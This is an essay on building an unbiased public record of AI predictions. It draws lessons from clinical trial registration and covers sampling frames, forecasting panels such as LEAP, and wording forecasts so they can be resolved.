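# Building an unbiased public record of AI capability and risk predictions

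## Why AI predictions are rarely scored, and how medicine came to register trials

A prediction record is a public list of dated predictions and their outcomes. For artificial intelligence (AI), it would cover what AI systems will be able to do by some date and what harm they may cause. Researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies constantly make such predictions in interviews, essays and podcasts, and other people make plans based on them. A few of these speakers also forecast on websites that keep score, but many of the most influential predictions never reach such a site, and usually nobody checks whether they were right.

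AI predictions are rarely scored largely because their wording is too vague. Suppose a well-known researcher says that AI "will soon handle most routine legal work". Two years later, law firms draft nearly all their contracts with AI but employ as many lawyers as before. The researcher can call the prediction a success because of the contracts, and a critic can call it a failure because of the employment figures. Both readings are defensible, since the researcher never defined "soon", "handle", "most" or "routine". If the researcher made a dozen such predictions, admirers will quote the ones that aged well and opponents will quote the rest. Forecasters also have a reason to stay vague, because someone who gives a date and a number can be plainly wrong, which rarely happens to someone who says "soon".

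A *forecast* is a prediction with a probability attached, or with a range of values or dates and the probability that the truth will fall inside it. The remark about legal work would become a forecast if it read, say, "a 60% chance that in the 2028 edition of a named survey, at least half of law firms will report that AI writes the first draft of most of their contracts". An *entry* is the forecast as the record stores it, with its author, date, exact wording, probability and *resolution criteria*. These criteria are the rules for what evidence, by what date, makes the prediction true or false. *Resolution* is applying them when the date arrives. If the survey no longer exists by then, nobody can apply the criteria, and the entry becomes *void*, which means that it counts neither for nor against its author.

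A single entry is weak evidence about a forecaster's judgement, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. Many entries together can show whether the forecaster has good *calibration*, meaning that events they give a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, events they give 90% happen about 90% of the time, and so on. Someone who gives a 90% chance to a hundred events, only 60 of which happen, is overconfident, and readers can discount their next "90%" accordingly.

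Calibration describes a whole set of forecasts, so it is meaningless if the forecaster can choose afterwards which forecasts to count. Anyone can look accurate by leaving out enough of their misses. Clinical researchers had a very similar problem, and they have spent more than twenty years trying to fix it.

### How medicine came to register its trials

A clinical trial gives a treatment to one group of people and compares them with another group. Doctors usually base their practice on the combined evidence of many trials, so missing trials are dangerous. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, against 48% of those with negative results. If a hundred trials had split evenly between success and failure, a doctor reading the journals would have found 49 successes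 and 24 failures, and would have thought that about two-thirds of the trials had succeeded.

*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this loss of whole trials, known as publication bias, from a subtler fault within published trials. Investigators usually measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. If they choose what to report after seeing the results, they can lead with whichever measure came out best. With twenty unrelated measures and the usual one-in-twenty threshold for statistical significance, a useless treatment will appear to affect at least one of them about 64% of the time. AI predictions have similar problems. Some failed forecasts are forgotten, as unpublished trials are, and some forecasters later explain what they "really" meant, which is like reporting a different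 measure from the one a trial set out to test.

The remedy is *preregistration*, which means publishing what the investigators will measure, and how, before anyone knows the result. In *Clinical Trial Registration* (2004), the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including leading ones such as *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had entered it in a public registry by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register. The editors exempted early trials that test only for major toxicity or for how the body processes a drug.

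The editors also set conditions for an acceptable registry. It had to be free for the public to search, open to anyone registering a trial, and run by a not-for-profit organization, with some way of checking that entries were valid. The only registry they knew of that met these conditions at the time was ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. They expected sponsors (the companies or institutions behind trials) to complain that disclosure would cause delays and reveal their plans to competitors, but argued that greater public confidence in research would outweigh these drawbacks.

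Some drug companies complied in form only, entering "investigational drug" as the name of the treatment. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) announced that the journals would treat a registration with empty or uninformative fields as inadequate. The journals also adopted a list of 20 required items that a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group had drawn up. The items included the funder, the medical condition, the target number of patients and the *primary outcome*, the main result by which the investigators agree in advance to judge the trial.

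WHO now lists 24 items. The additions include a summary of results and a statement on whether the investigators will share data on individual patients. WHO's example of a primary outcome specifies the outcome (depression), the measure (the Beck Depression Score) and the time (18 weeks after the end of treatment). "Patients will feel better" gives neither a measure nor a time, and most public predictions about AI also lack both.

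Journals can only refuse papers, which does not deter a company that would rather leave a trial unpublished. The US Congress therefore passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which required those responsible for many trials of drugs and medical devices to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov and post summary results there, whether or not a journal published them. The requirement took effect on 27 September 2007, according to the official summary, *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the detailed regulations in 2016 as *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission*, and sponsors have had to comply with them since 18 April 2017.

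*Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2016) describes the regulations' requirements. The responsible party must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, a little later than the journals allow. Results are due within 12 months after investigators finish collecting data on the primary outcome, though a sponsor still seeking approval for its product can delay them by up to two more years. Every outcome needs a named measure, a metric and a time point, such as blood pressure, as change from baseline, at three months. Readers can then tell whether the investigators later changed the outcomes. The responsible party must also submit the full protocol and statistical analysis plan with the results.

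NIH staff check each submission for errors, such as a group of participants with a mean age of 624. Until 2016, they published a faulty submission only after the sponsor had corrected it. Under the new rule, they publish it within 30 days regardless, with a disclaimer if problems remain. The keepers of a prediction record will face the same choice over badly worded entries. Holding an entry back until it is perfect would keep it out of public view, which is the problem registration was meant to solve.

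Legally requiring trials to report their results has helped less than one might expect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported in April 2026 that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered by the requirement had no results on file, and that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Lawyers at the firm McDermott, in *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. In October 2026 the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Europe has done no better. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, cites an academic study in which half of all European medicine trials were violating a new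 transparency law, and reports that the regulator began to act after 20 health groups complained in writing.

Some of the pressure has come from outsiders. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists American trials whose results are overdue and ranks their sponsors. Its builders started it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. They didn't need permission because the registry already showed which trials existed and when their results were due.

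### Whether registration changed what researchers report

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers all 55 large trials (direct costs above $500,000 a year) of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Kaplan and Irvin recalculated the results of each trial by the same method. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

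The most obvious explanation for the drop in positive results is that registration stopped investigators from picking out favourable results to report. Kaplan and Irvin tested several others. Comparing new drugs with effective older ones would have made benefits harder to show, but the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000, 64% after). Industry funding, which 23 of the 25 later trials had, would be expected to produce more positive results, not fewer. They did not think the supply of promising drugs had run out, since earlier studies had already tested nearly all the treatments. They acknowledged that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to add anything. The institute had also taken a much larger part in designing and running the later trials.

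Every trial after the dividing line was registered and no trial before it was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the results equally well. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show cause. The start dates in their tables are another reason for doubt. Of the 25 later trials, 12 began before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so their investigators cannot have registered there before starting. At best, they committed themselves partway through, before they published.

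Another result in the same study is less open to this objection. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their main result at the end, they could have reported almost half of these trials as successes, which is not far from the 57% in the earlier period. The comparison is between outcomes within the same trials, so better hospital care or a change of funder cannot explain it. The data do not show whether the earlier investigators chose their main results this way.

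Psychologists have gone further than registration. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes a format called the Registered Report, in which researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers judge the plan, and if the editor accepts it, the journal commits to publishing the finished paper whatever the results. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

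*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 published Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

A gap of 52 points is hard to dismiss, though some of it may come from the kind of study that people submit as a Registered Report. Many are replications, which repeat an earlier experiment, often because somebody doubts it. But a 96% rate of positive results is suspicious in itself, because psychology studies tend to have low statistical power. They often miss real effects, so many of them should come out negative. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the likely under-reporting of negative results. They call reduced bias a plausible factor in the gap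 between the two kinds of paper, but claim no more than that.

The parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a prototype of this idea at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, as Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) point out in *Registered reports*. They reviewed seventeen years of the journal and found what they call circumstantial evidence that the registered papers suffered less from questionable practices than the rest.

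The case for preregistration without a promise to publish is weaker. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) paired each of 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding Registered Reports, with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. They expected fewer positive results among the preregistered studies, but the average proportions were 0.69 and 0.68. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants against 116) and more often justified the sample size with a calculation. However, van den Akker and colleagues found no convincing evidence that preregistration had stopped anyone from adjusting the analysis to suit the data.

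The results disagree partly because the teams counted different things. Scheel and colleagues took one leading hypothesis per paper and accepted partial support as support. Van den Akker and colleagues counted all the hypotheses they could match to a result, and in unregistered papers nearly every test in the results section, which lowers the share of positive results. Two other teams, whose samples mixed Registered Reports with plain preregistrations, had found moderate gaps (0.64 against 0.79, and 0.48 against 0.66). Self-selection makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret, since researchers who volunteer to preregister may be more careful to begin with.

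Together, the studies support committing to publish results more strongly than they support registering a plan. The largest gap in psychology appears where a journal has committed in advance to print the result. The gap shrinks or disappears where researchers only register a plan and then submit their paper in the usual way. Researchers can also depart from a plan if nobody compares it with the paper. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, found that a third of the 389 registered trials they checked had changed a primary outcome by the time of publication. For AI predictions, this suggests that storing dated quotations will not do much on its own. The keepers of the record also have to commit, before the outcomes are known, to publishing how every prediction turned out.

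### What carries over to AI predictions

Most of the faults in AI predictions have a counterpart in trials, and a practice that medicine has already tried against it.

| Fault in AI predictions | Practice in clinical trials | Equivalent in a prediction record |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is too vague to judge | Each outcome needs a measure, a metric and a time point | Resolution criteria in every entry |
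| People remember the hits and forget the misses | Investigators register every trial before the first patient enrols | A rule, fixed in advance, for which people and statements the record covers |
| The author reinterprets the prediction later | Investigators name the primary outcome before they know the result | Locked wording, with any change dated and visible |
| Nobody reports how it turned out | Results fall due 12 months after data collection ends | A date by which the keepers must resolve each entry or declare it void |
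| Nobody checks the record itself | Outsiders use open registry data to name overdue trials | Open data that anyone can download and re-score |

The comparison with medical trials is limited because people who make AI predictions don't necessarily produce the evidence that would test them. A trial's sponsor runs the experiment. Under the American rule, the responsible party is the sponsor, or a lead investigator whom the sponsor has designated and who has access to the data and control over them. A legislature can therefore order a particular company to report results by a particular date. A person who forecasts that AI will raise unemployment by 2030 runs no experiment and has no results to report. Someone else would have to measure unemployment, and that might not happen. The keepers of the record must therefore take over the duty to report outcomes, and they will need time and money to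 investigate them.

A forecaster at least cannot hide an outcome such as the unemployment rate in the way a sponsor can bury a disappointing trial, whose result only the sponsor knows at first. But many of the outcomes that matter for AI are less public. The company that built a system may be the only one that knows what it can do before release, or how often it has misbehaved in testing. When such a company makes predictions about its own products, its position is much closer to a trial sponsor's, and the legal duties that some AI companies now face become relevant in a way that they are not for an academic or a journalist.

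A trial also provides more information than a prediction does. Investigators who follow several thousand patients can often learn something about a treatment from that one study. A prediction resolves to a single yes or no, and either outcome is compatible with a 70% forecast. So a trial registry is useful from its first completed record, but readers can learn little about a forecaster from a prediction registry until that person has a fair number of resolved entries. Someone who makes one bold claim about AI every few years may never have enough.

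Registration also does not correct a poorly chosen question. Prieto and colleagues note that it makes later changes easier to spot but cannot remove a bias already present in a trial's design. A sponsor can honestly register, run and report a trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative. Similarly, a forecaster can build a good record by predicting only safe things, such as that next year's models will beat this year's on some test, without addressing the questions on which people want advice.

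The largest difference between medicine and AI forecasting is that nobody can make AI forecasters register their predictions. Medical editors could require trial registration because investigators needed to publish in their journals, and because 11 journals acted together, so an author refused by one could not simply go to the next. Podcast hosts don't require guests to register predictions, and no licence depends on it, so speakers who find precise wording inconvenient can stay vague without penalty.

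The keepers of a record therefore have two ways to fill it. They can invite people to register their own forecasts, but then they will hear mostly from those who are already careful, as probably happened with the psychologists who chose to preregister. Or they can collect what influential people say in public, with or without their cooperation. This reaches the people whose predictions carry the most weight. But the keepers, unlike those of any trial registry, must then decide for themselves what an author meant by "soon", and the author can always reply that they misread the prediction.

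## Choosing whose predictions to record

Before inviting forecasts or collecting them from interviews, the keepers of a record need to set a *sampling frame*, a rule for which people and statements the record covers. If they set the rule afterward, they will already know how some of the predictions turned out, and that knowledge can affect which ones they keep.

Suppose an analyst makes 20 predictions about AI, gives each even odds, and gets about ten right. Her publisher prints only those ten on the cover of her next book, and readers are impressed because the chance of calling ten coin flips correctly is 1 in 1,024. But anyone who calls 20 coin flips will get about ten right and could print those. A hostile reviewer could list only her other ten predictions and make her look hopeless. Readers need to see all 20 to tell that she was right about half the time, as her odds implied.

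In *futurist predictions*, Dan Luu found that well-known futurists with poor records often picked a few old predictions that had come true, or that sounded vaguely like something that had, and used them to promote their next batch. One article credited Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but when Luu checked the list of predictions it cited, he put the figure at 7%. Lenient marking, which a sampling frame can't fix, probably explains much of that gap.

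Choosing people in hindsight causes a similar problem. If 1,000 people each make ten even-odds predictions, about one will get all ten right by luck, and may well become famous for it. Luu tried to avoid this by taking names from Wikipedia's list of futurists, which other people had compiled. All the futurists he took from it had poor records. He then added some better forecasters from memory for contrast, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison.

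### Recording the loudest claims

Some trackers select by prominence instead. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". On 4 September 2026 it listed 11 predictions, five of them settled, with one hit and four misses. The hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were by Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who all expected something to happen sooner than it did.

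Anyone who read only that page would conclude that most AI predictions are hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' predictions against the previous 18 months and concluded the opposite. AI experts, the public and *superforecasters* (people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main exception, and Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic.

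The periods differ (Hinton's prediction about radiologists dates from 2016), which may explain some of the disagreement. But the Ledger's selection method would over-represent misses even if most forecasters had been too cautious. Loud claims tend to be bold. Predictions that something will happen soon can also be checked first, while predictions that it will take a long time stay open for years. The Ledger includes Yann LeCun's prediction that human-level AI is about a decade away, but nobody can count it in his favour yet. For some years, such a record will mostly hold verdicts on people who expected fast progress.

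### Inviting volunteers

The easiest way to fill a record is to publish questions and let anyone answer. The website AI Digest did this with a survey on how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, analysed the results with AI Digest and another group. Most of the 421 respondents came through posts on X and AI Digest's newsletter.

Of the 421 respondents, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was a more than 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The survey can show how well these people forecast, but calling them "AI experts" in general would be a mistake, because few are senior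 researchers and few think the technology will develop slowly. People who expect slow development have less reason to follow such a newsletter.

Many famous people would be missing too. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, charts how named forecasters have changed their minds about when AI will automate most cognitive labour. It needed people who had published at least two precise forecasts using similar definitions, but found that most of the conventionally famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do generally don't update them.

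Volunteers can also choose which questions to answer, and someone who answers only the easy ones will look better than someone who answers them all. A small payment for answering most questions can discourage this. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*, panel members receive $200 for their first six months only if they forecast at least 80% of the projects posted in that time.

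### Recruiting a panel

A panel costs more, but its organizers decide whom to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new forecasting questions about once a month and later repeats some of the questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organizers wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they listed computer scientists who work on AI, economists, people in the AI industry, and staff at policy institutes. They found names through citation rankings, leading conferences and contributions to major AI models, among other sources. Of the 4,013 people listed, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys.

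Invitees could also recommend others. The resulting panel had 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 in industry and 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues also recruited 60 of the 67 superforecasters they invited, and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been especially diligent in earlier studies.

Since Murphy and colleagues had a list of invitees, they could check how respondents differed from invitees, which nobody can do for an open survey. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. The definition of such ties was broad and included anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Murphy and colleagues then reweighted the answers, which raised the company employees' share to 16%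 and lowered the share with ties to effective altruism to 12%. The main results hardly changed.

This is reassuring, but weighting uses the answers of company employees who responded to represent those who didn't. If the people who ignored the invitation know the most about unreleased models, weighting won't recover what they think.

LEAP pays each expert $2,000 a year for answering every survey, and each superforecaster $1,000. Members of the public get $8 a survey. If all 339 experts took part fully, their fees would total $678,000 a year, not counting accuracy prizes or staff time. Even with payment, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, though by only 4% between the second and the third. The panel has continued since then, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth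 Without Happiness* covers the tenth round, which closed in July 2026.

For this money, the organizers can see people change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of repeating a first-round question nine months later. The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in who was answering cannot explain this rise, as it could in a survey with new volunteers each year.

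The same round shows how much forecasts depend on who is asked. Assuming that AI will outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2100, the median LEAP expert expected most panellists to agree that it had done so by 2050. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines to surpass workers at every task, apparently including physical ones, by 2030. A newspaper could describe either group as "people who work on AI", yet AI Digest's respondents expected a harder milestone two decades sooner.

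A panel answers only the questions its organizers think to ask, and LEAP's reports mostly give group medians, so readers cannot use them to check whether a particular chief executive's predictions have held up. Organizers can also put their questions to AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading models forecast catastrophic risks.

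### Harvesting public statements

Collecting what people have already said is the only way to cover those who will neither volunteer nor join a panel. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well past thinkers had predicted technology decades ahead. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) explains that he wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. He remembered hearing of the "Big Three" of science fiction, looked up who they were, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

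Arb looked for predictions only in the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. It gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of that nonfiction, and searched them by computer and by hand. Contractors helped score the hundreds of predictions it found. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty on a five-point scale, from things already generally known to things no trend suggested, and offered critics $5 for every cell of the data they got changed. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky thought Asimov's successes were more impressive than Clarke's because they were less obvious.

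None of the three had given probabilities, so Arb could count correct predictions but could not measure calibration. The missing two-thirds of their nonfiction may also skew the results if the essays that survive in digital form are the ones people still enjoy reading. For living people, harvesting favours those who talk a lot in public and will miss a researcher whose forecasts circulate only inside a company.

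Spicer estimates in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that the original project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. At that rate, covering 100 people would take one person more than five years, though a year of someone's interviews is much less to read than a career's worth of writing.

Spicer tested whether a language model could take over finding and scoring predictions. In one newspaper article by Asimov, Arb had found 14 predictions and the model found 15. Spicer could match ten of Arb's to the model's, and Arb and the model gave the same score to seven of those. One article is a small test, and the model's count ranged from 12 to 17 across runs. But Spicer used OpenAI's o1, and later models would probably do better. He did not try to automate the collecting, which had taken most of the time.

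*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, proposes automating the whole process, under the name "reliability tracking". Software would compile a person's public statements, draw a sample of dated claims, and sort them into facts, predictions and promises. A language model would check each claim against later evidence, and the software would give the person a separate rating for each type. Forethought estimates that this would cost between a few cents and several hundred dollars per person, depending on how many claims the software checked and how thoroughly. The estimate covers running the models but not paying people to check the results or answer complaints, which may well cost more.

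Automated collection still requires deciding whose predictions to record. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, asked readers for names. Their suggestions can show whose track records interest them, but make a poor sample because readers can nominate opponents they expect to do badly.

### Tracking people who never agreed to it

Volunteers and panellists know that someone will score their predictions, but a researcher who speculates on a podcast has not agreed to this and may reasonably object to a permanent score based on a passing remark.

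If the keepers publish only the predictions they can score, the record could also make precise speakers look worse than vague ones, because only the precise speakers' failures would appear. The keepers can fix much of this by including vague predictions too and publishing a count for each speaker, such as "40 predictions, 3 of them precise enough to judge". Forethought suggests scoring a vague claim as a weighted average over its plausible meanings. The count is easier to defend, because averaging requires the keepers to decide what the speaker might have meant and how likely each meaning is.

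Readers may also copy the conclusions of the few people who rank highest instead of weighing the arguments, although without a record they are likely to defer to whoever sounds most confident. When ten commentators all follow the same forecaster, their agreement looks like independent support but adds no evidence. A high score may also mislead outside the subject in which someone earned it. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a much-admired forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, held up, while most of the political and cultural ones did not. This is a good reason to publish separate results for each subject, with the number of predictions behind them, rather than a single rating per person.

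A forecaster might also build trust by making sound, easy forecasts for years, then use that trust to promote a false one when a law or an investment depends on it. No record can rule this out, but people already take advantage of reputations that nobody has checked, and those are easier to build. The record's keepers can make it harder by showing how difficult each forecast was, as Arb did, so that a long run of safe predictions does little for a forecaster's reputation. Readers can help by not relying on one person for an important decision.

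Forethought also raises the risk of lawsuits, and suggests that the keepers publish their full method and make clear that they are only reporting its results. The keepers should also leave out people with no public influence, and print replies from those they include. This does not fully answer the objection about consent. Some people will still respond by giving fewer numbers in public, and the main deterrent would be the published count of vague predictions.

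### A rule to adopt

A small team could start with the rule below, which combines collected statements with a short panel survey. The numbers are suggestions, but the team should publish its own numbers before the year starts.

1. **People.** The record for 2027 covers the chief executives and chief scientists of the ten companies that used the most computing power to train their models, everyone on *TIME* magazine's latest list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 50 researchers drawn at random from the 200 most-cited authors in the field. The team saves a copy of each list on 31 December 2026.
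2. **Statements.** The team searches each person's papers, public posts and testimony, along with a published list of 30 podcasts and news outlets. It looks for every statement made during 2027 about what AI will do, or what will happen because of it. If it finds more than 20 for one person, it draws 20 at random.
3. **Vague statements.** These stay in the record and in the count, but receive no score.
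4. **Common questions.** Twice a year, everyone covered receives the same ten questions. The record shows who answered, who declined and who did not reply.
5. **Changes.** Nobody leaves the list during the year, and deleting a post does not delete the entry. New people join only on 1 January. Anything they said before then goes in a separate list, marked as collected in hindsight.
6. **Volunteers.** Anyone else may register forecasts, but the team reports their results separately.

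LEAP used similar sources to find its experts, so this choice of people has some precedent. Anyone who uses the record should know that the *TIME* list favours famous people and that the random draw of researchers only partly offsets this. Because the groups overlap somewhat, the rule covers at most 170 people and 3,400 harvested statements a year. Even at $300 a person, automated assessment would cost about $51,000, less than a tenth of what LEAP would pay its experts for a full year. The team would also need to pay people to read a sample of the original interviews and check what the software had missed.

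## Writing a prediction so that it can be judged

Under the rule above, the team sends everyone it covers the same ten questions twice a year. The questions must be worded so that a stranger can judge the answers years later, possibly over an author's objections. Murphy and colleagues started LEAP because public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts", and even they have had trouble with wording.

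An entry needs ten fields. Authors tend to leave out the ones that seem too obvious to state.

| Field | What the author writes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | One event or quantity, with every disputable word defined | The author and the critics each pick the reading that suits them |
| Measure and version | The test, survey or statistic, its edition, and how to average the results | A revised test or one lucky run decides the outcome |
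| Threshold | The number that separates yes from no | Any increase counts as success |
| Deadline | A date, and whether it applies to the event or to its confirmation | The author can always answer "not yet" |
| Source of truth | The publication or body that settles the matter | Each side cites different evidence |
| Probability | A number, or a range with a probability attached | Nobody can score the entry |
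| Conditions | Limits on such things as cost, computing power or human help | A result that the author never had in mind counts as a hit |
| Current value | The latest figure, its date and how someone calculated it | Forecasters start from a stale or incompatible number |
| Adjudicator | A named person, panel or program, with a voting rule | Authors end up marking themselves |
| Fallback | A second source, and the point at which the entry becomes void | The keepers choose a replacement after they know what it will show |

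The fallback is easy to forget, but it matters because AI companies often change their own measures. Epoch AI reported that AI Digest's survey lost a question when OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it rated.

### Gaps that authors find too late

In January 2017 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published a list of forecasts with a probability for each, and tried hard to make them checkable. When he scored them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), whether several had come true depended on details he had not thought to write down.

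Some of the forecasts concerned AI systems that learn to play several dozen Atari video games. Researchers score these systems as a percentage of a human tester's performance. Brundage gave an 80% chance that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% by the end of the year. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than its predecessors, and the best system with comparable resources reached only 223%. Marc Bellemare, an expert Brundage consulted, thought that this forecast and two related ones would have failed if computing power had been held equal. Brundage's forecasts had not included that condition, so he marked all three true.

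He had also given a 70% chance that an AI would score above 120% on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an especially hard game, but didn't say whether he meant an average or a best run. If one good run was enough, a system had done it in 2016, before he made the forecast. He decided that only a reliable result counted and marked the forecast false.

In another forecast, Brundage gave a 60% chance of "progress via deep learning" in the strategy game *StarCraft*. He added that he expected one of the top three programs in an annual tournament to use deep learning, a method based on large neural networks. The fourth-place program used it, but none of the top three did. A year later, he couldn't tell from his own wording whether he had meant the tournament result as a necessary condition for progress, a sufficient one or neither. He treated it as necessary and counted the forecast as wrong.

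He had been more careful with the word "impressive". He forecast something "really impressive" in transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to another, and listed results that would qualify, such as seven out of ten experts agreeing. But nobody convened ten experts, and he marked the forecast false based mainly on the opinion of one.

The last gap was the baseline for Brundage's forecast that some system would match an older one, A3C, using 5% as much data. It was unclear how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames of play, and by that figure the new system just missed the target. After comparing several papers, he settled on about a billion, which made the forecast correct.

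These choices make a large difference to Brundage's overall score. He used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brundage got 0.22. He calculated that his score would have been 0.31, clearly worse than always saying 50%, if the three Atari forecasts had required equal computing power. It would have been 0.17 if he had instead counted the single good run and the lesser *StarCraft* progress. He seems to have marked himself fairly, but readers should not have to rely on a forecaster's fairness.

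### One proof, several answers

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

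Two proofs arrived within 15 months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, and a proof checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of code and had no accompanying paper. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

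Most people would conclude that AI had helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem more than a year before the deadline, but under LEAP's criteria the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of LEAP's research, explains how a question's resolution rules affected his forecast. A Millennium Prize Problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025. Mayland noticed this and gave a 2% chance by the end of 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median, so the low figure did not reflect scepticism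 about AI.

The wait would run until November 2028 even if a journal had printed the Riemann proof on the day it was announced. LEAP's 2030 question is still open, but it can resolve yes only if publication happens by the end of 2028 and a prompt decision follows. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture came more than seven years after publication.

In September the institute called its process "deliberately unhurried" (Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026)). On 4 December it accepted that Alpöge's announcement concerned a formally verified proof, but said that "rigorous human understanding" was still to come (Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026)). The institute wants mathematicians to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct, and a computer check shows only that it is correct.

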